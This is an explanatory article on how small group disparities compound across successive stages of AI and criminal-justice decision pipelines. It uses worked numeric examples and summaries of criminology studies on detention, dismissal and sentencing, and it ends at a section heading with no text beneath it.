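# How small biases accumulate in multi-step AI decision pipelines, and which audits catch them

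## What it means for bias to accumulate across stages

An AI decision pipeline is a sequence of decisions about a person or case in which each step uses the output of the previous one. Bias accumulates when several steps treat two groups slightly differently and the differences combine into a larger gap than any single step would have produced. The differences can also offset each other, leaving little gap at the end. Social scientists recognized this problem in human institutions long before software made any of the decisions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the US National Research Council warned that researchers who find only a small effect of discrimination at each stage of a career (hiring, evaluation, promotion, pay) may conclude that discrimination hardly matters, even though the small effects can add up to a substantial difference over time.

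### Stages, rates and errors

For example, software analyzes video from a street camera and flags a person whose behavior it classes as suspicious. A second system compares the flagged face with a collection of photographs and returns a name. A third takes the name, the footage and any police record under that name, and recommends whether officers should act. Each of these is a stage, meaning one decision step in the pipeline, whether carried out by a model, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) or a person. If an officer reads the recommendation and decides whether to go out, that decision is a fourth stage. People whom the camera software does not flag never reach the second system.

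A stage's selection rate for a group is the share of group members reaching that stage whom it passes on. If 1,000 members of a group walk past the camera and the software flags 20, its selection rate for that group is 2%. A false positive is a case that a stage passes on but should have stopped, and a false negative is a case that it stops but should have passed on. What counts as an error depends on the stage's job. Suppose the camera software correctly flags a man trying car doors, but the second system identifies him as a stranger who looks like him. The identification is a false positive, and the police visit someone who was never in front of the camera.

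A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how often something happens to them, whatever its cause. Bias is the part of a disparity that a stage produces between people who are alike in what the decision should depend on. Suppose the software flags one group twice as often as another. It may be misreading that group's clothing or gestures. Or the group's members may work more night shifts, and the software flags anyone who crosses the parking lot after midnight. That rule applies equally to everyone who crosses at that hour, so the disparity is bias only if the hour is not a proper ground for suspicion, and measurement can't settle that question. A stage with equal rates can still be biased. If one group gives less cause for suspicion than the other but the software flags both equally often, it treats the first group more harshly than its conduct warrants.

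Researchers can better isolate bias by comparing people who started out alike. The National Research Council describes Mickelson's survey of schools in the Charlotte–Mecklenburg district. Among pupils who had scored in the top tenth in second grade, white pupils were about four times as likely as Black pupils to be in the highest English track by eighth grade, and a disparity remained after she controlled for prior achievement, family background and other factors. This is evidence of an unwarranted disparity, which is a difference in how groups are treated among people with the same underlying need, risk or merit. The comparison can't show which decision was at fault, because six years of schooling lie between the test and the placement.

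A comparison that starts partway through a pipeline counts the effects of earlier stages as part of the explanation for a disparity, even if those stages were biased. In 1982 Alfred Blumstein calculated that if the racial make-up of American prisons matched that of arrests, offense by offense, 42.7% of prisoners would be Black. The actual figure was 48.3%. By this measure, arrests account for most of the disparity, and bias in the courts could explain only the rest. But arrest is also a stage in the pipeline, and the National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023), which reports the calculation, points out that if police concentrate their patrols in Black neighborhoods, the extra police contacts can show up in this kind of analysis as a difference in offending.

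### From the Matthew effect to cumulative disadvantage

The modern literature on how small differences grow began with *The Matthew Effect in Science*, a 1968 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks, Merton described how well-known scientists tend to get more credit than obscure ones for similar work, and how that credit attracts resources that make more work possible. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

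Later writers applied the idea to cumulative disadvantage, the growth of a group's disadvantage over successive decisions or over time. The criminologists Kurlychek and Johnson (2019), in *Cumulative Disadvantage in the American Criminal Justice System*, find two senses of the term in the literature. In the strict sense, disadvantage grows in proportion to its present size, as interest on a credit card debt grows with the balance. In the looser sense, separate disadvantages at successive points add up, like debts on several cards. Both could occur in the camera case. Disadvantage would grow in the strict sense if every flag went into a person's record and a longer record made the next flag more likely. It would add up in the looser sense if the camera software over-flagged a group, the matching system misnamed its members more often, and the third system recommended action against them more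 readily, each for unrelated reasons. Nothing would compound in that case, but the group would still be much worse off at the end. Kurlychek and Johnson add that the two senses call for different evidence. Finding the strict kind requires following disparities over time and from stage to stage, while finding the looser kind requires models of indirect effects and of how disadvantages interact.

A 2006 review by the sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich divides the field more finely. *Intersectionality and Opportunity-Weighted Cumulative (Dis)advantage* (Hale, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the two main approaches, which together with Kurlychek and Johnson's account yield four forms. The first approach, strict accumulation, has a simple form, in which having a resource such as wealth tends to generate more of it. It also has a path-dependent form, in which success leads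 to later success through something it brings, such as the grants that let a scientist produce more. The second approach is named after Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan, who modeled how people attain their place in society. In its basic form, a fixed status such as race keeps affecting outcomes, directly and indirectly, at successive points. In its interactive form, status also changes how much a given setback harms someone. Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab found this interactive pattern in US four-year colleges, where an unfavorable early choice harmed disadvantaged students more than others.

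Hale and colleagues object that this leaves out the chance of reaching the next step. A typical study compares how much a college education adds to the lives of Black and white graduates, without accounting for how much less likely Black students were to graduate. They propose multiplying the size of each loss by the probability of suffering it. The objection also applies to pipelines, because comparing only the people who reached a late stage omits everyone the earlier stages removed.

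A claim that bias accumulates is also clearer when it specifies what is growing. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, separate a change in one person's position from a change in the distance between people, and show that the distance can widen while both people gain or both lose. Something similar regularly happens in pipelines that end in an arrest, where every stage releases some members of both groups but the disparity between the groups can still grow. If the camera software flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, and police finally act against 1% and 0.25%, the difference shrinks from five percentage points to three quarters of a point, but the ratio doubles from two to four. Someone who reports only the difference will therefore conclude that the pipeline narrowed the gap, and miss the increase in the ratio.

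Under the right conditions, a very small initial advantage can grow into a large and lasting one. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two identical groups in which members of whichever group is currently ahead get a slightly better chance of reaching high status. Chance opens the first gap, and the slight edge then makes it large and lasting. The model is deliberately simple, and its result depends on a loop in which today's outcomes alter tomorrow's chances. A police system that adds its own arrests to the files it later searches has such a loop, but a pipeline that handles each person once and keeps no record does not. Even where there is a loop, Merton himself cautioned against assuming that early growth will continue, calling "the extrapolation of local exponentials" notoriously misleading in a later essay that Bask and Bask quote.

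Identifying what caused a widening gap is harder still. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, proved that for any model in which success reflects differences in talent, there is a path-dependent model that predicts the same histories of success. Their theorem concerns careers, but it is a reason to be cautious about any log of outcomes. Even a long record of who did well and when may fit both a process that favored some people and one that only registered existing differences between them.

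### Why criminal justice is the model case

Researchers have studied accumulation most closely where officials decide in a fixed order, as in criminal justice. Police choose whom to stop and arrest, prosecutors choose which arrests to charge, and judges decide on detention and sentences for the people charged. Later officials cannot correct the omission of someone whose case never reached them. Most defendants go through these steps in the same order, and each step leaves a record, so researchers can follow a case from one stage to the next.

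Courts also show how one decision can influence the next. Sutton (2013), in *Structural bias in the sentencing of felony defendants*, argues that officials with heavy caseloads know little about any particular defendant, and that the most prominent facts they have are often other officials' earlier decisions. A prosecutor or judge may then treat an earlier adverse decision as evidence that the defendant is dangerous or guilty. His main example is pretrial detention. Defendants jailed before trial plead guilty more often than those who are free, and judges sentence them more harshly. Studies of sentencing usually control for detention, so they compare detained defendants with other detained defendants. If race affected who was detained, these comparisons miss that effect.

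The camera pipeline has the same structure. The third system receives a name and a flag, and unless someone designed it to check them, it will treat both as facts about the person.

When people make the decisions, though, each stage does not always disadvantage the same group. *Cumulative Disadvantage* found that Black and Latino defendants were more likely than white defendants to be detained and imprisoned, but also more likely to have their cases dismissed. Dismissals can correct weak arrests, in which case the later stage partly undoes an earlier one.

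Unlike an arrest or a court decision, a stage in an AI pipeline can be run again on altered input. An engineer can send the same case file through a model twice, changing only the name, and compare the answers, whereas nobody can repeat an arrest with only the man's race changed. Language models may answer the same question differently on different runs, so one pair of answers proves little, and altering a face in a video is liable to alter other things too. Still, this method offers a way around the problem that Gelastopoulos and colleagues identified, because the tester changes the cause directly and does not have to infer it from the record.

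The other difference is that one model may serve several stages. An arresting officer, a prosecutor and a judge have different training and habits, so one of them may notice what another missed. But a company can use a single language model to summarize a file, score it and recommend what to do. If that model misreads a certain dialect as hostile when it writes the summary, it may well do so again when it scores the same person's statement. The score then largely repeats the first judgment instead of adding a second opinion, and errors that independent stages would have spread over many people may fall on the same ones.

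### Benefit pipelines and burden pipelines

Some pipelines lead to a benefit, such as a job, a loan or a place at college, and others to a burden, such as an arrest or a fraud investigation. Selection rates are calculated the same way for both, but passing on a smaller share of one group harms that group in hiring and spares it in policing.

The error that harms the person being assessed also differs between hiring and policing. In hiring, a false negative harms a qualified applicant whom some stage turned away, while a false positive harms mainly the employer. In policing, a false positive sends officers to an innocent person, while a false negative harms whoever the missed offender hurts next. An auditor who checks a hiring system only for false positives, or a face-matching system only for false negatives, therefore measures the error that matters less to the people being assessed.

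Many real systems combine stages where being passed on helps a person with stages where it harms them. Being passed on usually moves a welfare claim closer to payment, but the office may also run a fraud check, and being selected for that is bad for the claimant. Anyone who combines the rates across stages first has to record whether being passed on helps or harms the person at each one.

Burden pipelines also harm people before the final stage. The National Academies cite evidence that a day or two in pretrial detention measurably harms even people who are later released and never tried. If a camera system leads police to detain twice as many innocent people from one group as from another, and prosecutors then drop every one of those cases, the two groups will have identical conviction rates even though one has spent twice as many nights in jail. In a benefit pipeline, the early harm is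 harder to see. An applicant rejected by the first filter usually never learns why, and the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job, so there is the least evidence about the false negatives that matter most.

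## Calculating the combined effect of small disparities

The share of a group that reaches the end of a pipeline is the product of the group's selection rates at every stage, provided each rate is calculated only from the people who reached that stage. Suppose 1,000 people enter, 200 pass the first stage and 50 of those pass the second. The rates are 20% and 25%, and 0.20 × 0.25 is 5%, or 50 people in 1,000. The 200 cancels because it is the numerator of the first rate and the denominator of the second. In a longer pipeline, every intermediate count cancels this way.

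The same holds when comparing two groups. A stage ratio is one group's rate at a stage divided by the other's, among those who reached it. The end-to-end ratio is one group's rate of the final outcome divided by the other's, among everyone who entered. Writing the stage ratios as r1, r2 and so on, and the end-to-end ratio as R:

R = r1 × r2 × … × rn

log R = log r1 + log r2 + … + log rn

The second line is useful because a sum is easier to divide among stages than a product. If three stages have equal ratios, each contributes a third of log R.

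Bower, Strauss and colleagues derived this result in *Fair Pipelines* (2017) for a company that interviews some applicants and hires some of the interviewees. If qualified members of one group are 1 + ε times as likely as those of the other to be interviewed, and 1 + δ times as likely to be hired once interviewed, their overall chance of being hired is (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as high. When ε and δ are small, this is close to 1 + ε + δ, so adding small percentages gives nearly the right answer over two or three stages but a less accurate one over ten.

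### Why the product needs no independence

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the exact combined rate even if the stages are not independent, as long as each rate is measured among the people who reach that stage. Suppose two stages would each flag the same 10% of the general population, and only people flagged by the first reach the second. The second stage then flags everyone who reaches it, so the rates are 10% and 100%, and the combined rate is 10%. Multiplying 10% by 10% would wrongly give 1%, because the second 10% is the rate for the general population, not for the people who reach the second stage.

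Multiplying the stages' rates assumes independence when each rate comes from a separate test. The result is then accurate only to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases that reach each stage in use, and the two can differ considerably.

The rates must also use the same definition of a qualified person at every stage. Bower and colleagues' derivation follows people qualified for the job through both the interview and hiring stages. They point out that a company may judge its interview stage by a different standard, such as who has a good résumé. Someone with the right skills who never had guidance on writing a résumé is then excluded from the first rate but belongs in the second, so the product of the two rates no longer describes anyone's chances of being hired.

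### A worked example

The figures here are invented. In the camera pipeline, 100,000 innocent people from each of two groups walk past the camera. Each system wrongly passes on some of the people who reach it, and the last system recommends a police stop.

| Stage | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Stage ratio | People remaining, A | People remaining, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the pipeline | | | | 100,000 | 100,000 |
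| Wrong flag | 5% | 5.5% | 1.10 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Wrong identification | 2% | 2.2% | 1.10 | 100 | 121 |
| Recommendation to act | 50% | 55% | 1.10 | 50 | about 67 |

Innocent members of group B are a third more likely to face a police stop, even though no single system treats them more than 10% worse, because the disparities multiply (1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 ≈ 1.33). An observer who saw only the final counts, 50 and 67, would struggle to prove this disparity, because chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

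Equalizing the rates at one stage would lower the end-to-end ratio to 1.21, no matter which stage it is. Bower and colleagues show the same thing with a company that has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, holds 20 interviews and makes two hires. Tripling minority applicants' relative chance of selection at only the interview stage or only the hiring stage leads to an expected 0.5 minority hires in either case.

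The choice of which system to equalize does matter to the people who drop out along the way. Equalizing the camera software would spare 500 members of group B a false flag. Those flags, along with 21 extra misidentifications, would remain if the third system were equalized instead.

### How many small disparities make a large one

The usual test for a large disparity in US hiring is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

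The rule's official standing is now weak. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful, and the US Office of Personnel Management has removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) intends to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave a projected date of November 2026 for the final rule, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the civil rights statute, under which employers can still be liable for practices that fall harder on one group without good business reason.

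Researchers still use a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 as a threshold. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports one comparison in which every other racial group had a lower selection rate than white applicants, but no ratio fell below 0.80. That result passes if the algorithm is the only stage, but if it is the first of several, the ratios from each stage are multiplied together, and a few more like these could bring the overall ratio below 0.80.

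| Ratio at every stage | Last end-to-end ratio above 0.80 | First end-to-end ratio below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.801 after 11 stages | 0.785 after 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.815 after 4 stages | 0.774 after 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 after 2 stages | 0.729 after 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.850 after 1 stage | 0.723 after 2 |

An employer could check five hiring stages one at a time, find that one group passes each stage at 95% of the other group's rate, and still hire from that group at only 77% of the other's rate.

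Calculations like these depend on what a "5% bias" means. *Bias Cascade*, an interactive web page about a hiring funnel, says that four stages of 5% bias create "much more" than a 20% disparity. That is an exaggeration if 5% means that one group's pass rate is 1.05 times the other's at each stage, since the ratio after four stages is 1.22. But if 5% means five percentage points, the combined disparity depends on the pass rates. If each stage passes 25% of one group and 20% of the other, the ratio is 1.25 per stage and 2.44 after four stages.

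The effect of a bias in scores depends on the cut-off. Suppose a model lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out scores are), and both groups' scores otherwise follow the same bell curve. If the employer keeps everyone above the other group's midpoint, the stage ratio is 0.92. If it keeps only those who would be in the other group's top 10%, the ratio is about 0.84, and at the top 1% it is about 0.76. The model's bias is the same in all three cases, but at the strictest cut-off the ratio for a single stage falls below four-fifths.

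The table also makes the strong assumption that the ratio stays the same from stage to stage. The National Research Council cites a simulation by Martell and colleagues (1996) in which very small biases at each level of an organization produce a major bias at the top. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the large effect takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles and requires a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, equal spread of ratings in both groups, and employees who leave at random at a low, steady rate. When leaving depended more strongly on performance, the effect shrank. Differences in how widely each group's ratings varied could often matter more than the gap in averages.

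Software can run five stages in seconds, so the decades are not an obstacle. The other conditions still apply in part. Stages do not remove people at random, and those who remain may differ from the original group in ways that change the next ratio.

### Stages that offset each other

A ratio below one at a later stage can offset a ratio above one at an earlier stage. If the first two systems in the camera pipeline each have a ratio of 1.10 and the third has 0.80, the end-to-end ratio is 1.10 × 1.10 × 0.80, or 0.97. The groups' final outcomes are almost equal, though all three stages treat the groups differently. Repairing only the third system, bringing its ratio to 1.00, would raise the end-to-end ratio to 1.21.

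Bower and colleagues' company shows how equal overall hiring rates can hide large disparities at each stage. In one version, minority applicants have three times the majority's chance of an interview, but a third of its chance of being hired once interviewed. In another, the two ratios are swapped. Both versions end with an expected 1.8 majority hires and 0.2 minority hires, exactly in proportion to the 90 majority and 10 minority applicants. But the company interviews five minority applicants on average in the first version and fewer than one in the second.

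A later stage in a benefit pipeline can repair only so much, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. Suppose an employer interviews 50% of one group and 10% of an equally qualified second group, then hires 30% of the first group's interviewees. To match the first group's overall hiring rate of 15%, it would have to hire 150% of the second group's interviewees. It could close the gap only by hiring fewer people from the first group. Bower and colleagues make the same point about a company that interviews just one or two minority candidates. Even hiring all of them may not make the result fair, so the company has to get the early stage right.

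Burden pipelines have no such ceiling. A prosecutor can drop any number of cases, so a later stage can in principle cancel any excess of wrongful arrests in the final count, though it cannot undo jail time already served.

### When any one stage can cause the harm

Selection rates multiply because a person must pass every stage to reach the final outcome. In some pipelines, however, any single stage can trigger the harm. For example, a benefits office might run three fraud checks on each claim and open an investigation as soon as one check flags the claim. A claimant avoids investigation only by clearing all three checks, so the clearance rates multiply, and the investigation rate is one minus their product.

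Suppose each check raises an alarm on 5% of one group's claims and 5.5% of the other's, counting only claims that cleared the earlier checks. After three checks, the office investigates 14.3% of the first group's claims and 15.6% of the second's, a ratio of 1.09. This is slightly less than the 1.10 at each check, whereas three ratios of 1.10 in the camera pipeline multiplied to 1.33. Adding checks widens the gap in percentage points, from 0.5 after the first to 1.3 after the third, but doesn't compound the ratio.

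If the alarm rates are 50% and 55%, the office investigates 87.5% of one group and 90.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 1.04, which is close to equality. The shares that escape investigation are 12.5% and 9.1%, a ratio of 0.73. Both ratios are correct, but only the second would fail the four-fifths test.

Even at a single stage, a disparity can look small in pass rates and large in rejection rates. If a stage passes 99% of one group and 98% of the other, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99, but the stage rejects the second group twice as often. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it would treat this as close to parity. After five such stages, 95.1% of the first group and 90.4% of the second remain. The ratio is then 0.95, still well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, although the stages have rejected 4.9% of the first group and 9.6% of the second.

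Which ratio to use depends on whether most people pass or fail. When a job has a hundred applicants, nearly everyone fails, so the useful comparison is between groups' pass rates. In a routine benefit renewal, nearly everyone passes, so the ratio of pass rates stays close to one. Failure rates are more useful there because the people harmed are the few whom the office turns down. An auditor who reports both rates and the number of people behind them has less room to pick whichever ratio suits a preferred conclusion.

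### When a stage reacts to the disparity it inherits

So far the stage ratios have been fixed numbers. In practice a stage may treat a group worse because earlier stages did, or may correct for them. A simple model separates this reaction from whatever bias the stage would show anyway. Let D(k) be the logarithm of the accumulated ratio after k stages, starting from D(0) = 0. Then:

D(k) = b + (1 + c) × D(k − 1)

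In this formula, b is the disparity that each stage adds regardless of what came before, and c is how strongly the disparity from earlier stages affects the stage's own disparity. The stage's own log ratio is b + c × D(k − 1), and adding it to the accumulated disparity, D(k − 1), gives the formula. The model is therefore consistent with the product identity and only adds an explanation of how the stage ratios arise.

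After three stages D(3) = (3 + 3c + c²) × b. With b set to log 1.1, so that a stage with nothing to react to has a ratio of 1.10, the accumulated ratios are:

| Stages | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.77 | 7.25 |

When c is 0, each stage adds its own disparity independently of the others, as in the worked example. This is cumulative disadvantage in the looser sense. Kurlychek and Johnson attribute such effects in the courts to stereotypes that officials share, which lead each official independently to judge the same defendants as more dangerous.

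A positive c matches the strict sense, in which existing disadvantage produces more disadvantage. Kurlychek and Johnson give the example of an early judgment that someone is dangerous, which later officials treat as a signal. A yes-or-no flag from the camera software could not affect the second system this way, because everyone who reaches that system has been flagged. A suspicion score could, if the software inflates it for members of one group and the later systems weigh it. The first error would then affect the result again at each step.

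A negative c fits neither sense, because each stage undoes part of the disparity from earlier stages. Prosecutors who dismiss weak arrests have this effect. When c is −0.5, the ratio levels off at 1.21, because at that point each stage removes as much disparity as it adds.

The shape of the growth is a poor guide to which case applies. Even when c is 0 and no stage responds to earlier treatment, the ratio rises by 10% of its current value at every stage, as a debt grows with interest. The strict sense applies only when stages do respond to earlier treatment. On the log scale, the steps are equal when c is 0 and grow when c is positive. The last entry in the table also shows why the model should not be extended too far. A constant c of 0.5 soon implies ratios that may be impossible, because real selection rates cannot exceed 100%.

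A disparity can grow across stages even if only the first stage is biased. If b is log 1.1 at the first stage and zero afterwards, the ratio stays at 1.10 when c is 0 but reaches 1.24 by the third stage when c is 0.5. For discrimination in general, the National Research Council likewise distinguishes an incident that does lasting damage without recurring from one that makes further discrimination more likely. Telling them apart requires knowing when each incident occurred.

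Stage ratios alone aren't enough to determine c either. With c at 0.5, the three stages in the table have ratios of 1.10, 1.15 and 1.24, but three independent stages with increasing bias could produce the same ratios. A tester who ran each system separately on files with no trace of earlier decisions would find a ratio of 1.10 each time and predict a combined ratio of 1.33 for a pipeline whose real ratio is 1.57.

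To estimate c, the tester has to change what a stage inherits and keep everything else the same. For the third system, the tester could run the same files twice, once with the original suspicion scores and once with scores adjusted to remove the difference between the groups. If the stage ratio drops from 1.24 to 1.10, the inherited scores account for the drop. The result for one pipeline may not hold for another. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) found that racial gaps grew between stages in some runs of clinical AI agents and shrank in others, while *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) found no measurable change in unequal treatment when several agents shared a decision.

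## How criminologists measure accumulation, and what they found

Criminologists estimate accumulation from case records because they cannot send a defendant through the courts twice with one earlier decision changed. They use four main methods, each measuring something slightly different, so headline percentages from different studies often can't be compared.

All four rely on regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with race when other recorded facts, such as the charge and the defendant's prior record, are the same. The results often come as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Comparing odds makes a disparity look larger than comparing chances does, and this difference grows as the outcome becomes more common.

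### Chaining probabilities along each route

Multiplying stage rates works when there is only one way through a pipeline. Courts offer several. A defendant may be detained or released before trial, and may then plead guilty or go to trial, which makes four routes to prison. The researcher estimates the chance of each decision given the decisions before it, multiplies along each route, and adds up the routes:

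P(prison) = sum over the four routes of P(detained or released) × P(plea or trial, given detention status) × P(prison, given both)

The two trial routes need one more factor, the chance of a guilty verdict.

The method picks up disparities that carry over from earlier decisions. Suppose courts detain 40% of one group and 50% of another, then imprison 30% of detained defendants and 10% of released ones, whatever their group. Although sentencing adds no disparity of its own, 18% of the first group and 20% of the second go to prison.

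Sutton applied the method to 11,505 men charged with felonies in 40 urban US counties in 2000, using data that followed each man from charge to sentence. He fitted separate models for detention, guilty pleas and sentences. Each later model included the earlier decisions and let their effects differ by race. A fourth model, based on 3,943 cases that went to trial, estimated the chance of a guilty verdict. He then used the four models to calculate the expected outcome for the average white, Black and Latino defendant.

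To control for how serious a case was, he used the arrest charge instead of the conviction charge. Prosecutors often reduce charges to obtain a guilty plea, so the conviction charge is partly a result of the process under study, and controlling for it could hide some of the bias. He estimated how strongly each conviction offense predicted a prison sentence, then used those estimates to rate the seriousness of every man's arrest charge.

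| Route to prison | White | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, convicted at trial | 0.29% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| Detained, convicted at trial | 0.23% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| Released, pleaded guilty | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Detained, pleaded guilty | 8.5% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| All routes | 14.9% | 18.7% | 18.8% |

Counting from the initial charge, Black and Latino men were about 26% more likely than white men to go to prison, a difference of just under four percentage points. The two routes through detention account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between Black and white men, and for all of the gap between Latino and white men. Sutton's 95% range for the chance of prison runs from 12.2% to 17.6% for white men and from 15.4% to 21.8% for Black men, so the true disparity could be much smaller or larger than 26%.

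Detention roughly tripled the odds of a more severe sentence, about equally for Black and white defendants. It hurt Black men more overall mainly because courts detained them more often. Courts detained Latino men more often still, but detention raised their sentences somewhat less. Latino men also pleaded guilty less often than others, and defendants who don't plead guilty tend to get harsher sentences, but those who did plead guilty got an unusually large reduction. Sutton found that sentencing added racial disparities of its own, but found no sign that earlier decisions counted more heavily against minority defendants at that stage. This fits the looser sense of cumulative disadvantage better than the strict one.

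Of the men in Sutton's sample, 44% were never convicted and another 11% were convicted only of misdemeanors, so a study of sentenced felons would have left out more than half of them. Sutton's own figure starts at the charge, so it leaves out police decisions about whom to arrest.

### Estimating whole combinations of outcomes

Chaining gives a total for one final outcome, so it misses harm done earlier in the process, such as months in jail awaiting trial. Another approach treats the whole sequence of decisions as the outcome. The researcher lists every sequence a case can go through, ranks them from harshest to mildest, and estimates each group's chance of each one.

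*Cumulative Disadvantage*, by Besiki Kutateladze and three colleagues, did this with 185,275 cases that the Manhattan district attorney's office accepted for prosecution and closed in 2010 and 2011. About 26,000 were felonies and the rest misdemeanors. The data came from the office's case-management system, and the researchers interviewed 16 prosecutors to learn how staff recorded decisions.

They first analyzed each decision separately. Compared with similar white defendants, Black defendants had 48% higher odds of detention and 30% higher odds of a sentence to jail or prison. In misdemeanor cases, their odds of a plea offer that included time behind bars were 67% higher. Latino defendants had 14% higher odds of detention and 21% higher odds of such a plea offer, with no clear difference in sentencing. But both groups had about 35% higher odds of having their cases dismissed, so a researcher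 who looked only at dismissals would have concluded that the system favored Black and Latino defendants.

For felonies, the researchers then estimated the chance of each combination, setting other recorded factors at their averages:

| Combination, from harshest to mildest | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, not dismissed, incarcerated | 28% | 33% | 30% | 15% |
| Released, not dismissed, incarcerated | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
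| Detained, not dismissed, not incarcerated | 14% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Released, not dismissed, not incarcerated | 23% | 17% | 20% | 27% |
| Detained, dismissed | 12% | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Released, dismissed | 18% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

In the top row, Black defendants have a 33% chance of the harshest combination, compared with 28% for white defendants. The researchers calculated that 361 more of the 7,226 Black felony defendants went through all three adverse outcomes than would have if their chances had matched those of white defendants.

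The fifth row is just as important for a pipeline that imposes burdens. It shows that Black defendants were also more likely to be jailed on a case that prosecutors or judges later dropped. Those cases count as lenient outcomes in a study of dismissals and are left out of a study of sentences.

Every felony case must fall into one of the six combinations, so each column should add up to 100%. Three columns nearly do, but the Asian column adds up to 91%, so the smaller differences in that column deserve little weight. A model that estimated all six combinations together would have made each column add up to 100%.

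### What a dismissal may correct

Higher dismissal rates for Black and Latino defendants can mean that prosecutors went easier on them or that police brought weaker cases against them. Suppose police arrest 100 people from each of two equally large groups on solid evidence, plus another 20 from the first group and 50 from the second on weak evidence. If prosecutors drop every weak case and keep every solid one, they dismiss 17% of the first group's cases and 33% of the second's. Measured from arrest, this looks like leniency toward the second group, although the prosecutors applied the same standard to everyone. Both groups end up with 100 remaining cases, but 30 more people in the second group were arrested and then had their cases dismissed.

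There are some signs of this in Manhattan. The district attorney's office accepted 96% of the cases police brought, which means that many weak cases another office might have rejected at the start would have had to be dismissed later. Defendants with prior arrests were also more likely to have their cases dismissed, as we would expect if police were more willing to arrest familiar suspects on thin evidence.

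But *Cumulative Disadvantage* offers another explanation, that victims and witnesses were less likely to turn up in these cases. Dismissals were slightly more common for arrests in Harlem than in the richest neighborhoods, which gives this some support. The office's data contained neither the reasons for dismissals nor a reliable measure of the evidence, and the researchers call their explanations "highly speculative." The pattern also didn't hold for violent felonies, where there was no significant racial difference in dismissals.

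Even if the dismissals corrected weak arrests, they came after the detention decision, too late to prevent part of the harm. Detained defendants also had only about a third of the odds of dismissal that released defendants had. Treating a high dismissal rate as compensation for harsh treatment elsewhere assumes that the dismissed cases were as strong as everyone else's, which the data can't show.

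### Splitting a gap into direct and indirect effects

Path analysis traces how an early difference affects a later outcome. The researcher draws a diagram in which each arrow stands for an assumed effect, such as detention making prison more likely, and uses regression to estimate the strength of each effect. Multiplying the estimates along a path gives that path's contribution, and adding the contributions of all the paths gives the total effect.

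In 2009, after public criticism that police and courts treated Black suspects more severely, the county prosecutor's office in a large northern US city asked criminologists to examine its felony cases. They followed 3,459 people indicted for felonies, 2,443 of them Black and 1,016 white, and recorded bail amounts, detention, type of lawyer, past imprisonment and sentences.

One path runs through lawyers. Black defendants were less likely to hire their own lawyer (an arrow of −0.48), people with hired lawyers were less likely to be detained (−0.76), and detained people were more likely to go to prison (0.52). The two minus signs cancel, and the path contributes −0.48 × −0.76 × 0.52, or 0.19. These values are on the model's own scale and are not percentages, but their relative sizes can be compared:

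| Path from race to a prison sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.13 |
| Through detention alone | 0.11 |
| Through lack of a hired lawyer, then detention | 0.19 |
| Through past imprisonment, then detention | 0.08 |
| Through past imprisonment alone | 0.10 |
| Through lack of a hired lawyer alone | −0.13 |
| Total | 0.48 |

The three paths through detention add up to 0.38, most of the total. The direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers modeled each decision separately, they found a clear gap between Black and white defendants only in detention. They found no significant difference in charge reductions, the chance of prison after conviction or sentence length. Black defendants as a group were still more likely to end up in prison.

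The negative entry reflects an odd result: hiring a lawyer kept people out of jail before trial, but once the model accounted for pretrial detention, people with hired lawyers were more likely to go to prison. The researchers suggest that private lawyers, who appear in these courts less regularly, may be at a disadvantage in plea negotiations. The difference between the groups in hiring lawyers both helped and harmed Black defendants, and a study that reported only the sum would have missed both effects.

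A serious weakness of path analysis is that the researcher assumes which factors cause which. Suppose a defendant threatened a witness and the data didn't record it. One judge might detain him for the threat and another might imprison him for it, but the model would treat the detention as the cause of the prison sentence. Controlling for many variables makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

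The paths through past imprisonment together contribute 0.18, and without them the total falls to 0.30. Judges in this court may legitimately consider a defendant's record, so whether to count these paths as bias depends on whether one thinks the records are a fair account of past conduct or the product of biased policing and sentencing. The same question arises with any AI system that uses police records.

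### Pooling weak evidence from several stages

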